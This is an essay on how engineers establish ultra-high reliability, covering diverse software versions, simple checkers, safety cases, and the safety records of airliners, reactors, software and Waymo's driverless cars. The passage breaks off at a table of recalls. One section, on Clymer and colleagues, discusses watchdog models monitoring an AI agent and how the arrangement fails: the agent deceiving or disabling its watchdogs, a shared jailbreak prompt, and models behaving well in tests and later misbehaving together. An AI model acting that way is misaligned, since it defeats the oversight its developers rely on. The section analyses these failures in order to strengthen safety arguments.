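Two copies of a program contain the same faults, so running both does not protect against them. One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and choose the result by vote. Whether this works as well as separate hardware depends on how often the programs fail on the same input.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly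 ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and in some cases as many as eight failed together.

Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random 10% of those and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000.

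Supporters of multi-version programming objected that the researchers had not followed the method closely enough and had accepted programs after too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that the method's ability to achieve ultra-high reliability, or to do better than other ways of building software, was an "unproven" hypothesis. They also questioned the ethics of relying on it when lives were at stake. The criticisms may explain why the students' programs had so many faults, but better programmers would still face the same hard inputs. The experiment also could not show how separate teams cope with an error in the specification, because all 27 programs were based on the same one.

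Later researchers used the data to argue for diversity. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis by Les Hatton, who found that a majority vote among three versions was on average five to nine times as reliable as a single version typical of the time. This gain is useful but much smaller than independent failures would give. If three programs each failed independently on one input in 1,000, a majority vote would be wrong on about three inputs in a million, making it more than 300 times as reliable as a single program. Hatton relied on this one experiment, so his figure may not apply to other programs.

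Reviews since then have mostly agreed that diversity helps, but that nobody can calculate by how much. Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence of some improvement but no agreement on its size. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, cite aircraft controls and railway signals as industrial systems where diverse software appears to have worked well. But they consider assessing how far two versions depend on each other essentially as hard as assessing the whole system from outside. Butler and Finelli had argued in 1993 that no experiment could establish independence between versions at ultra-high reliability.

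Regulators have disagreed too. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European aviation regulator, EASA, does not accept careful development as the only protection against a common fault that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. It encourages the use of dissimilar software but does not require it. In 2022 the FAA and EASA were still trying to reconcile their positions.

### A simple checker over a complex system

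Engineers can pair a complex program with a much simpler one that only prevents dangerous behaviour. Koopman calls these the "doer" and the "checker". The doer might be a machine-learning system that chooses a car's path. The checker is conventional software, built to a higher integrity level, with full responsibility for safety. Engineers define a region of safe behaviour, usually excluding some behaviour that is actually safe to keep the checker simple. If the doer leaves that region, the checker triggers a response such as braking.

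The checker can catch the doer's error without identifying its cause. A speed limiter works equally well against a sensor fault, a programming error and a situation that nobody has ever seen. It can also be simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

Burns and Littlewood reason about systems with deadlines much as Littlewood did about Sizewell B's simple backup. One channel has all the features, and engineers measure how long its calculations take. The other has only the critical functions, and engineers calculate an upper limit on its running time, so it may never miss a deadline. This argument assumes that the deadlines are right. If they are too long for stable flight, the aircraft can be in danger even when both channels meet every deadline.

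A checker has the same problem if it does not detect the danger. Suppose a doer chooses an unsafe path once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses one unsafe path in 10,000. If these errors are independent, the car takes an unsafe path once in ten million hours. But suppose that 1% of the unsafe paths occur because the perception system that both programs use fails to detect a pedestrian. The car then takes an unsafe path about once in 100,000 hours, however good the checker's rules are.

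Koopman considers perception the hardest part of a driverless car to make trustworthy, and his 2018 talk showed question marks in place of a solution. A checker with its own sensors could help, particularly if it only has to detect that something is in the way, without identifying it. Wentworth's rule "don't hit things" works on this principle, but it cannot protect someone no sensor detects.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

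Most of these methods deal with parts that break or software that departs from its specification. But a driverless car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, because the design does not suit the situation. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

The standard describes how such a hazard develops. A triggering condition exposes a weakness in some part of the system, that part produces a wrong output, and the output may make the car behave dangerously. For example, a car might encounter a kind of stop sign absent from its training data. The car may drive into the junction if its software fails to recognize the sign, but there is no danger if the software mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping. Engineers can interrupt this sequence at any point, by retraining the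 software, using a second kind of sensor or making the car approach every junction slowly.

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios so that they can deal with them. They cannot list the ones they do not find, but before release they have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to monitor cars in use to check their estimate of that risk and to detect new risks as the world changes.

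The standard therefore includes find-and-fix refinement. The rate at which test cars encounter new kinds of failure can help engineers estimate the remaining risk, within the usual limits of testing. The standard gives engineers a sensible way to organize the search for unknown scenarios, but it doesn't enable them to identify the ones they have missed.

### Safety cases

No single method covers everything, so engineers combine evidence from different methods in a safety case. They state a claim about the system, divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, report that six industries in the United Kingdom use this approach. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram so that an assessor can trace a claim such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city by day" to the test or analysis that supports it.

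UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, centres on the safety case. Developers must build their own argument, address a long list of hazards and common mistakes, and submit the case to independent assessment. The standard does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles. Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim after release. For instance, if the case relies on cars almost never passing within a metre of a pedestrian, the company should count how often they do. If the assumption is wrong, the count could show this before anyone is killed, provided that near misses happen first.

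A safety case can be persuasive and wrong. The people who write it want the system approved, and they cannot present evidence about a hazard they have not thought of. Clymer and colleagues recommend that assessors also review a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous, and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. Someone with different experience who argues the risk case may think of hazards that the developers missed, although neither side would raise a hazard unknown to everyone.

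### Arguing for AI systems through fault tolerance

Clymer and colleagues apply these ideas to advanced AI. They use "black swan" more loosely than Taleb does, to mean any rare but catastrophic failure. They conclude that developers cannot show that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely, because tests may miss the rare input that triggers such a failure. They suggest that developers instead argue that no catastrophe will follow when one system misbehaves.

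Safety engineers can give a car independent brakes on each wheel. A brake cable that rarely snaps may survive every test and still snap in some of the cars sold, but the driver can stop as long as the other brakes work. Similarly, developers could have "watchdog" models monitor an AI agent, so that several models would have to fail at once to cause a catastrophe. The developers would measure how often each model misbehaves on its own and show that these failures are unlikely to coincide.

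Developers would then have to rule out failures with a shared cause, and Clymer and colleagues list several. The watchdogs may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. A user may find a prompt that defeats all the models, or the agent may find a way to deceive every watchdog. The models might also behave well during tests and wait for an opportunity to misbehave together. Some of these have plausible remedies, such as training the watchdogs on different data and measuring whether their errors still coincide. Releasing the system in stages would reveal a gradual rise in separate failures but might not give warning of a coordinated one.

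The researchers rate such arguments as moderately strong at most, because developers may not think of every shared cause. They call the small arrangement of an agent and its watchdogs "particularly dubious", since the models see many of the same inputs. That judgment seems right, given Knight and Leveson's finding that programs written by different people failed together on the same hard cases. AI models trained on similar data may have even more in common. Brakes are also easier to separate than an agent and its watchdogs, because the agent might try to disable the watchdogs.

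### Where Taleb and the engineers differ

Taleb and safety engineers give much of the same advice. Both recommend redundancy, and both often prefer limiting the harm from an event to predicting it. The rule about aircraft brakes is an example of limiting harm this way. The single-failure rule also fits Taleb's view that people can find out what would break a system without knowing what will happen to it.

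Taleb and the FAA differ more on how severe an event to prepare for. Taleb objects to building levees only as high as the worst known flood. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider turbulence, lightning and other outside conditions only up to a severity set by certification standards and precedent. Margins give some protection beyond that, but manufacturers need not plan for weather much worse than the standards describe.

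Taleb and safety engineers disagree most sharply about small probabilities. The FAA relies less than one might expect on its target failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, which looks like the kind of number Taleb distrusts. It generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable, and meeting the target is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of errors by crews and maintenance staff. It also exempts emergency exits and lighting from the probability rules and requires particular design features instead, because evacuations vary too much to estimate their likelihood.

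When engineers do calculate a tiny probability, they usually multiply the rates of separate failures, each common enough to measure, while the bankers Taleb criticizes extend a curve from small losses to large ones. The doubtful step in the engineers' method is the assumption that the failures are independent. Engineers can look for connections by tracing the wiring and remove them by moving a pipe or giving each channel its own power supply, whereas a bank cannot take a market apart to see which prices will fall together. But engineers can remove only the connections they find. In the example with two channels, if they overlooked a shared cause of just 1% of failures, the true rate would be about 100 times the calculated one.

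## The service records of airliners, reactors and commercial software

Engineers who overlook a shared cause in their calculations may still discover it once the system has run long enough. Airliners, nuclear reactors and commercial software have all run for decades while engineers repaired what failed, but the results have been very different.

### How safe airliners have become

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents to Western-built jets from 2016 to 2025. Its figures, combined with the cumulative totals to the end of 2014 that Flight Safety Foundation published, imply about 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures in that decade. The rate was about 0.27 in the decade before and averaged about 1.2 from 1959 to 2005.

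Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated a passenger's chance of dying each time they board a scheduled flight anywhere in the world. The table combines their results as reported by ScienceAlert and Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*.

| Period | Chance of dying per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| **1968–1977** | 1 in 350,000 | |
| **1978–1987** | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
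| **1988–1997** | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| **1998–2007** | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| **2008–2017** | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| **2018–2022** | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

For 2025, the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, counted four fatal accidents, or 0.11 per million departures. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight, because the two bodies include different flights and events. Boeing counted three, and so did Airbus in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Both manufacturers left out the year's worst crash, Air India Flight 171, because investigators had not yet determined its cause.

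That crash killed 260 people, two-thirds of the 387 deaths ICAO counted. Anyone relying on the manufacturers' figures would get the number of accidents nearly right but miss most of the deaths. By ICAO's count, deaths rose 31% that year even though the fatal accident rate fell 60%. A single year is also a poor guide to the accident rate. IATA counted one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025.

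### How aviation learns from failures

Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes must make sure that someone investigates, and the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft can take part. The investigators' job is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. When they or the manufacturer find a dangerous fault, a regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires every operator of that aircraft type to inspect or repair its planes.

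In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded about 170 aircraft with the same plug until technicians had inspected them. The inspections found loose bolts on other aircraft, so one failure led to repairs on aircraft that had not failed.

Aviation also collects reports of near misses. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. *When Failure is an Option* (2009), by John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, opens with one of the best-known near misses. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines. The crew restarted them and landed safely. Having four engines had provided no redundancy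 against ash. Aviation authorities later set up a network of centres to warn pilots about volcanic ash.

Reports like these let engineers fix a hazard before it kills anyone. Suppose a hazard causes a crash one time in 100 and does no harm the other 99 times. If crews report every harmless occurrence and engineers fix the hazard after the first report, it has a 1% chance of causing a crash before the fix. If crews report only one in ten, the chance is about 9%.

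The system also has to be quick. IATA is concerned that delays in accident investigations could hold back improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

### Downer's explanation

In *Rational Accidents* (2023), Downer argues that jetliners are more reliable than ought to be possible. Engineers rely on tests and models, which never reproduce the world exactly. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he describes a "march of nines". To build a system that fails at most once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to account for whatever might happen in 10,000 hours. To reach 100,000 hours, they have to account for conditions ten times as rare. At each step, a misunderstanding becomes more likely to invalidate the calculation. Downer calls the resulting failures "rational accidents" because the engineers had good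 reasons for their mistaken beliefs.

Before the Boeing 787 entered service, Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. Two did so in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents outside. This find-and-fix refinement did not depend on knowing exactly what had started the fires.

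Downer estimates that the critical systems of airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. Tests could not have shown this in advance, and even the service record cannot show it for a particular system. According to Boeing, Western-built jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a low failure rate requires three billion hours without a failure, so this record would be too short even if every jet had carried the same system and it had never failed.

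The service record does support an estimate of the average rate at which a catastrophic failure condition causes a fatal accident. From 2016 to 2025, airliners flew about 650 million hours and had 31 fatal accidents. Boeing attributes five of these mainly to the failure of an engine or other component, which is one per 130 million hours. If an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, as Concorde's regulators assumed, each one leads to a fatal accident about once in 13 billion hours on average. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some accidents in other categories, such as loss of control, also began with a technical fault.

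Downer attributes this reliability to decades of learning from failures. Engineers calculated what they could, then used each failure to find something their tests and models had missed. For this to work, companies had to pay for investigations, accept findings of fault and forgo attractive innovations, because experience with an old design is a poor guide to a very different one. Downer doubts that regulators can fully enforce these habits. They can require more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but they can't define precisely what counts as light. *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) describes this kind of oversight as regulating the social in place of the technical.

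The missing bolts on the door plug worried him because they were not a rational accident. It is obvious that a panel needs its bolts. He thought the mistake might be a sign that Boeing's culture had deteriorated, though he cautioned against drawing large conclusions from small samples.

### Objections to Downer

Airliners have changed substantially over time. Airbus divides jets into four generations, and the latest ten-year fatal accident rates are 0.14 per million flights for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. The rates for the first two generations were 2.45 and 1.11 when their data series ended, decades apart. Airbus credits new technology for much of the improvement. Terrain warnings and better navigation displays helped third-generation crews avoid flying into the ground, and fourth-generation computers stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits. The rate of loss-of-control accidents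 was 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third.

Airbus has an interest in this explanation, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The comparison also doesn't isolate technology, because newer aircraft may fly more often for airlines with better training and maintenance, or from better-equipped airports. But the differences between generations are large, and technology probably explains at least some of them.

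The speed of the improvement also suggests airlines did more than fix one hazard at a time. Between the midpoints of the last two decades, the cumulative number of jet departures grew by a factor of about 1.4, while the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. In the power-law model of repair, the failure rate falls at most in inverse proportion to cumulative exposure, so the extra flying would have cut the rate by at most about 30%. Better technology, broader repairs and the retirement of old aircraft could account for the difference.

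Most fatal accidents also do not begin with a broken part. Barnett (2019) found that a passenger's risk of death per boarding from 2008 to 2015 was one in 20 million on airlines from the richest countries and one in a million on those from the least developed, although many of these airlines flew the same types of aircraft. The death risk per flight on US airlines fell by 95% between 1994–96 and 2007–15. Pilots, maintenance and air traffic control must explain much of this variation. The overall accident rate is therefore strong evidence that aviation as a whole has improved, but only indirect evidence for Downer's claim about machines.

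New airliner types have also mostly started well. By Boeing's count, the A380, A220 and A330neo have never had a hull loss, meaning an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair. If reliability depended on long experience with each type, new types should be much more dangerous at first. Downer can answer that engineers apply most of what they learned from older aircraft to new ones. This is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test unless someone can say in advance how much a design can change before that experience no longer makes it reliable.

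### Reactors and predicted core damage

Nuclear operators also investigate failures and share reports, but they have far less experience to learn from. The world's roughly 440 power reactors run for about 3.9 million hours a year in total, while Western-built jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. A hazard that occurs once in ten million hours would occur about eight times a year among the jets and about once every two and a half years among the reactors. Reactors also differ from one another more than jets do, so a repair to one may be irrelevant to another.

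Reactor engineers most want to avoid core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt. They estimate its frequency in a probabilistic risk assessment, which uses event trees as well as fault trees. An event tree starts from a mishap such as a broken pipe and traces what happens if each safeguard works or fails. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the frequency of core melts at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. Westinghouse estimates about one in two million for the AP1000, a newer reactor.

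The observed frequency depends on what one counts. Power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 15,000 of them in light-water reactors, the most common kind.

| Events counted | Number | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe accidents at power plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima)** | 3 | 1 in 6,700 reactor-years |
| **Reactors damaged in those accidents (three at Fukushima)** | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
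| **Severe accidents at light-water reactors (without Chernobyl)** | 2 | 1 in 7,500 |
| **Severe accidents plus four smaller ones that melted some fuel (Fermi 1, Lucens, and Saint-Laurent twice)** | 7 | 1 in 2,900 |

Leaving out Chernobyl, whose design was unusual and had known weaknesses, hardly changes the frequency, because it removes a quarter of the operating experience along with one accident. Adding the smaller accidents more than doubles the frequency, but they involved early or experimental designs, and many assessments would not count such limited melting as core damage. Military and research reactors have also had accidents, but counting those accidents would require adding the reactors' operating time.

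If every power reactor had matched the 1975 estimate, the expected number of severe accidents by now would be one, and the chance of three or more would be 8%. The record is worse than the estimate but does not refute it. If the true frequency were one in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more would be about one in 900. One tsunami disabled the cooling of all three Fukushima reactors, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence against the estimate.

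Even this comparison is rough, because many older assessments left out earthquakes and floods, and each applied to a particular plant rather than the world's fleet. The record since Fukushima is also only weak evidence that accidents have become rarer. Reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident, but there would be a 41% chance of this even if the old frequency of one in 6,700 reactor-years still applied.

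Regulators can get more information from near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only its thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the coolant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the plant's problems had given it about a 0.6% chance of core damage in the preceding year, hundreds of times what risk assessments predict for a typical reactor. Such an estimate measures how close the plant came to disaster, but it relies on the same kind of model that may have omitted the hazard beforehand.

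### The dispute over nuclear accident costs

Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, the physicist who developed the dragon-king theory, avoided these models by analysing past losses in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, first released in 2015. They estimated the dollar cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, and Fukushima accounted for about 60% of the total cost. They found that accidents costing at least $20 million had become rarer per reactor, especially after Chernobyl. Moderate losses had also shrunk after Three Mile Island, but the tail had become very heavy, with an exponent α of about 0.55.

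If that is right, operators learned to prevent ordinary accidents but not the worst ones, much like Wentworth's fire insurer. An exponent below 1 also makes the average loss under the fitted curve infinite. The researchers estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In a 2016 summary of their work, the period was 60 to 150 years.

The range shows how uncertain the estimate is. Only a few very large losses determine the shape of the tail, so α could easily be different. Real losses also have some limit, so the infinite average is a property of the curve, not of the industry. Dollar costs are a questionable measure of safety too, because they depend on decisions about evacuation, clean-up and replacement power. Two governments' responses to the same release of radiation could have very different costs.

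Supporters of nuclear power also object to predicting modern accidents from old reactors, since operators have added safeguards after each disaster. The researchers did not trust the industry's own risk assessments for extreme accidents. Both objections have some merit. Historical losses may overstate the risk of an improved reactor, but nobody has enough experience with improved reactors to say by how much. By the rule of three, 440 AP1000s would have to run for about 13,600 years without core damage to show that the design meets its estimated rate.

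Nuclear accidents also lead to losses elsewhere in the industry, which plane crashes rarely do. In this respect reactors resemble Taleb's banks more than his airliners. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and Germany brought forward its exit from nuclear power.

### What IBM's customers found

Software vendors can collect more experience than reactor operators, because thousands of customers run the same program. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM analysed faults that customers had reported in the company's software between 1975 and 1980. About a third of these faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. The table groups his estimates for one product. The last column is each fault's frequency multiplied by the number of such faults.

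| One fault causes a failure about once in | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| **5,000 years** | 34% | 0.7% |
| **500 to 1,600 years** | 47% | 5% |
| **50 to 160 years** | 15% | 16% |
| **5 to 16 years** | 3% | 36% |
| **1.6 years** | 0.7% | 43% |

In Adams's data, fixing the most common 2% of the faults would prevent about two-thirds of the failures. The rarest third of the faults cause less than 1% of the failures in his table. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, treats that third as a share of the failures when he argues that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures because the rest are too rare.

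The rare faults still matter if the software has to be extremely reliable. Across the whole range, these figures correspond to a β of about 1.6 in the power-law model, so fixing faults one at a time would take nearly 500 times the exposure to cut the failure rate to a tenth. Adams could count only faults that some customer had already run into. With 1,000 installations running for five years, a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years has a 37% chance of never appearing, and one that occurs once in 50,000 years has a 90% chance, so the programs probably contained rare faults that nobody had reported.

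Adams concluded that customers should install fixes in advance only for the few faults that cause frequent trouble, which tend to show up soon after release. For most other faults, customers should wait until they are affected. A fault that strikes once in 5,000 years has a 0.2% chance of affecting a given customer in ten years. If the fix is more likely than that to cause a new failure, the customer is better off without it. This advice assumes that all failures do about the same harm. If a rare failure could kill somebody, the customer should weigh the harm as well as the chance. The advice also doesn't suit security flaws, because failures from them may no longer be rare once an attacker knows about them.

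Companies rarely publish both their faults and the running time behind them, so newer data of this quality are scarce. Ladkin reports that by 2005, good practice left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code. He also reports that the British company Praxis achieved 0.22 on a helicopter landing system in 1997 and 0.04 on a smart-card project in 1999, or about six and four defects in total. With four faults, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound limits the expected failure rate to at most one in 680,000 hours after a million hours of use. That rate is very good for commercial software but about 15 times too high for ultra-high reliability.

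Widely shared software can also spread a failure as efficiently as a fix. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within about 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

### When refinement has worked

The three records suggest that refinement needs five conditions to make a system very safe. The first is enough exposure for hazards to appear. Airliners have this because so many fly and because near misses reveal hazards more often than crashes do. IBM's software had enough exposure to reveal common faults but not the rarest, and reactors have too little to confirm their predicted accident rates.

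Each failure must also be small enough for the system to survive and improve. A plane crash may kill hundreds of people, but other aircraft can keep flying and be made safer using what was learned. Losing a reactor may put its operator out of business and force people nearby to give up their homes.

Engineers find hazards sooner when staff report them honestly. If staff conceal nine out of ten occurrences of a hazard, engineers need about ten times as much operating experience to find it. The engineers must also be free to blame their own company's design.

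A stable design keeps old experience relevant and limits the number of new hazards. Engineers can still improve it, and Airbus's data show that a new warning system can remove a whole class of accidents. But each change has to remove more risk than it adds, and engineers need time to find out whether it does.

Finally, the same repair has to work in many places. The door-plug inspections protected a whole fleet because its aircraft had the same part. But systems that share a part also share its faults, so a common repair helps only when failures appear one at a time. Failures from loose bolts usually do, but a bad software update may cause many at once.

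### What an old record can't show about a new design

A safety record applies only to the system that produced it and the people who ran it. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, new companies began flying jets under the same national rules as the established ones. Most of the newcomers had no fatal accidents in their first years, but each had flown too little for that to be strong evidence of safety. *Airline Safety* found that, as a group, their death risk per flight from 1979 to 1986 was 12 times that of the established airlines.

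The same applies to aircraft. A new type with a fatal accident rate of 0.04 per million flights, like Airbus's fourth generation, has a 96% chance of completing its first million flights without a fatal accident. A type ten times as dangerous still has a 67% chance. After a million flights, the belief that a new type is as safe as its predecessors therefore still rests mainly on the similarity of their designs, which can mislead. The 737 MAX was a modified version of an aircraft with a long service record, and two of them crashed within five months of each other.

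Concorde carried passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident until July 2000, when one crashed near Paris and killed 113 people. The fleet had made only about 90,000 flights, so that one crash raised its rate from zero to about 11 fatal accidents per million flights, roughly ten times the average for jets up to 2005. By the rule of three, its record before the crash was consistent with a rate as high as 33 per million.

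## The service record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a new design, as Concorde was, but they gain experience far faster. Waymo, which runs the largest fleet in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove 50.7 million of those miles from April through June, about 3.9 million a week. It had roughly 3,000 cars in December 2025. Its engineers look for failures, fix them and send the new software to the whole fleet, so its taxis are the largest current test of find-and-fix refinement on open roads.

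Nearly all the useful statistics concern Waymo. Its competitors publish little or no mileage, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without it.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Companies have to report driverless crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Waymo compares the number of its more serious crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It calculates the human rate from police reports and traffic data for ordinary streets in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police.

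By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo (2026) had earlier reported a 94% reduction in serious crashes over 220 million miles to the end of March.

The 95% figure implies only about three serious crashes, where the human rate would have produced 58. On the Poisson model, a count of three is consistent with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Waymo also waits for a police report before it counts a crash as serious, so late reports could add to the three. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the human rate. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would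 be about 74%.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 977 incidents that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They kept 159 crashes, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, which they compared with about 900,000 police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same urban areas.

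| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Driverless miles** | 271 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| **Human baseline** | Streets where Waymo drives, adjusted for unreported crashes | Whole urban areas, no adjustment |
| **Fewer crashes worth reporting to the police** | Not in its main results | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| **Fewer crashes with any injury** | 82% (about 79% to 85%) | 81% (68% to 89%) |
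| **Fewer crashes with serious injury or death** | 95% (about 85% to 99%) | No estimate |

The two injury results agree closely, although the baselines differ a lot in some cities. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. In Phoenix, the adjustment explains almost the whole difference.

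The insurers' study relies on subjective judgments about which crashes a reasonable person would report, and its injury result is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. The researchers did not know whether another seven crashes had injured anyone. If all seven had, the reduction would be 72% instead of 81%. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

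### What the comparisons leave out

Both comparisons exclude motorways, where people drive fastest, and cover only a few cities, none with much snow. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, but its crash data do not yet include these cities. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new places or to other companies.

About half the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, which must explain some of the reduction in injuries. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and it says its own airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

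Average human drivers are a fairly low standard, since they include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and they drive older cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which it worked on with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has a good estimate of how many miles they drive.

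Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police statistics do not count untouched vehicles either. If a Waymo stopped without warning and the driver behind swerved into a tree, Waymo would not count the crash.

### Whether the record supports a claim about deaths

Waymo's service record does not yet show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same areas were in one about every 45 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as those drivers would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

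Waymo's total has since come close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. At least two fatal crashes since 2024 have involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him. Waymo's software does not seem to have caused either crash, but the human baseline also counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, regardless of fault.

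At the human rate Teoh and colleagues found, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, and the chance of two or fewer would be 6%. That is encouraging, but a third fatal crash would raise the figure to 15%. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. If its cars really have half as many fatal crashes as human drivers, they would need to drive about 900 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. At the current pace, that would take roughly three more years.

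Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from speeding and drunk driving. But the crashes had all involved human drivers, so the researchers could not test for mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

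### Whether the cars are getting safer

If refinement is working, the crash rate should fall as the miles accumulate. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the first 170 million miles, and the figure was still 82% at 221 million and 271 million. These percentages are based on running totals, so they change slowly. Subtracting one total from the next gives an estimate of about 27 injury crashes for April to June 2026 alone, where human drivers would have had about 161. That is 83% fewer, about the same as before.

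This does not mean that repairs have stopped working. The fleet was expanding into new areas, and it may have taken many repairs just to keep the same advantage over human drivers. In the power-law model with β at 2, the extra driving would have cut the crash rate by only about 10%, too little to detect in 27 crashes. Waymo pools the results of many software versions because separate results would have less statistical power. The record is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but it tells us little about how much of that advantage came from finding and fixing failures on the road.

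Many of the remaining crashes are hard for Waymo's engineers to prevent. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. The reduction in these collisions was only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at junctions. In the two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another vehicle hit the back of a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo hit the vehicle in front twice.

### Recalls

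Individual failures provide more direct evidence about repair. American companies must recall a product with a safety defect, even if they have already fixed it with a software update. Waymo's recall notices to NHTSA through the end of 2025 include these four.

| Recall | Cars | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
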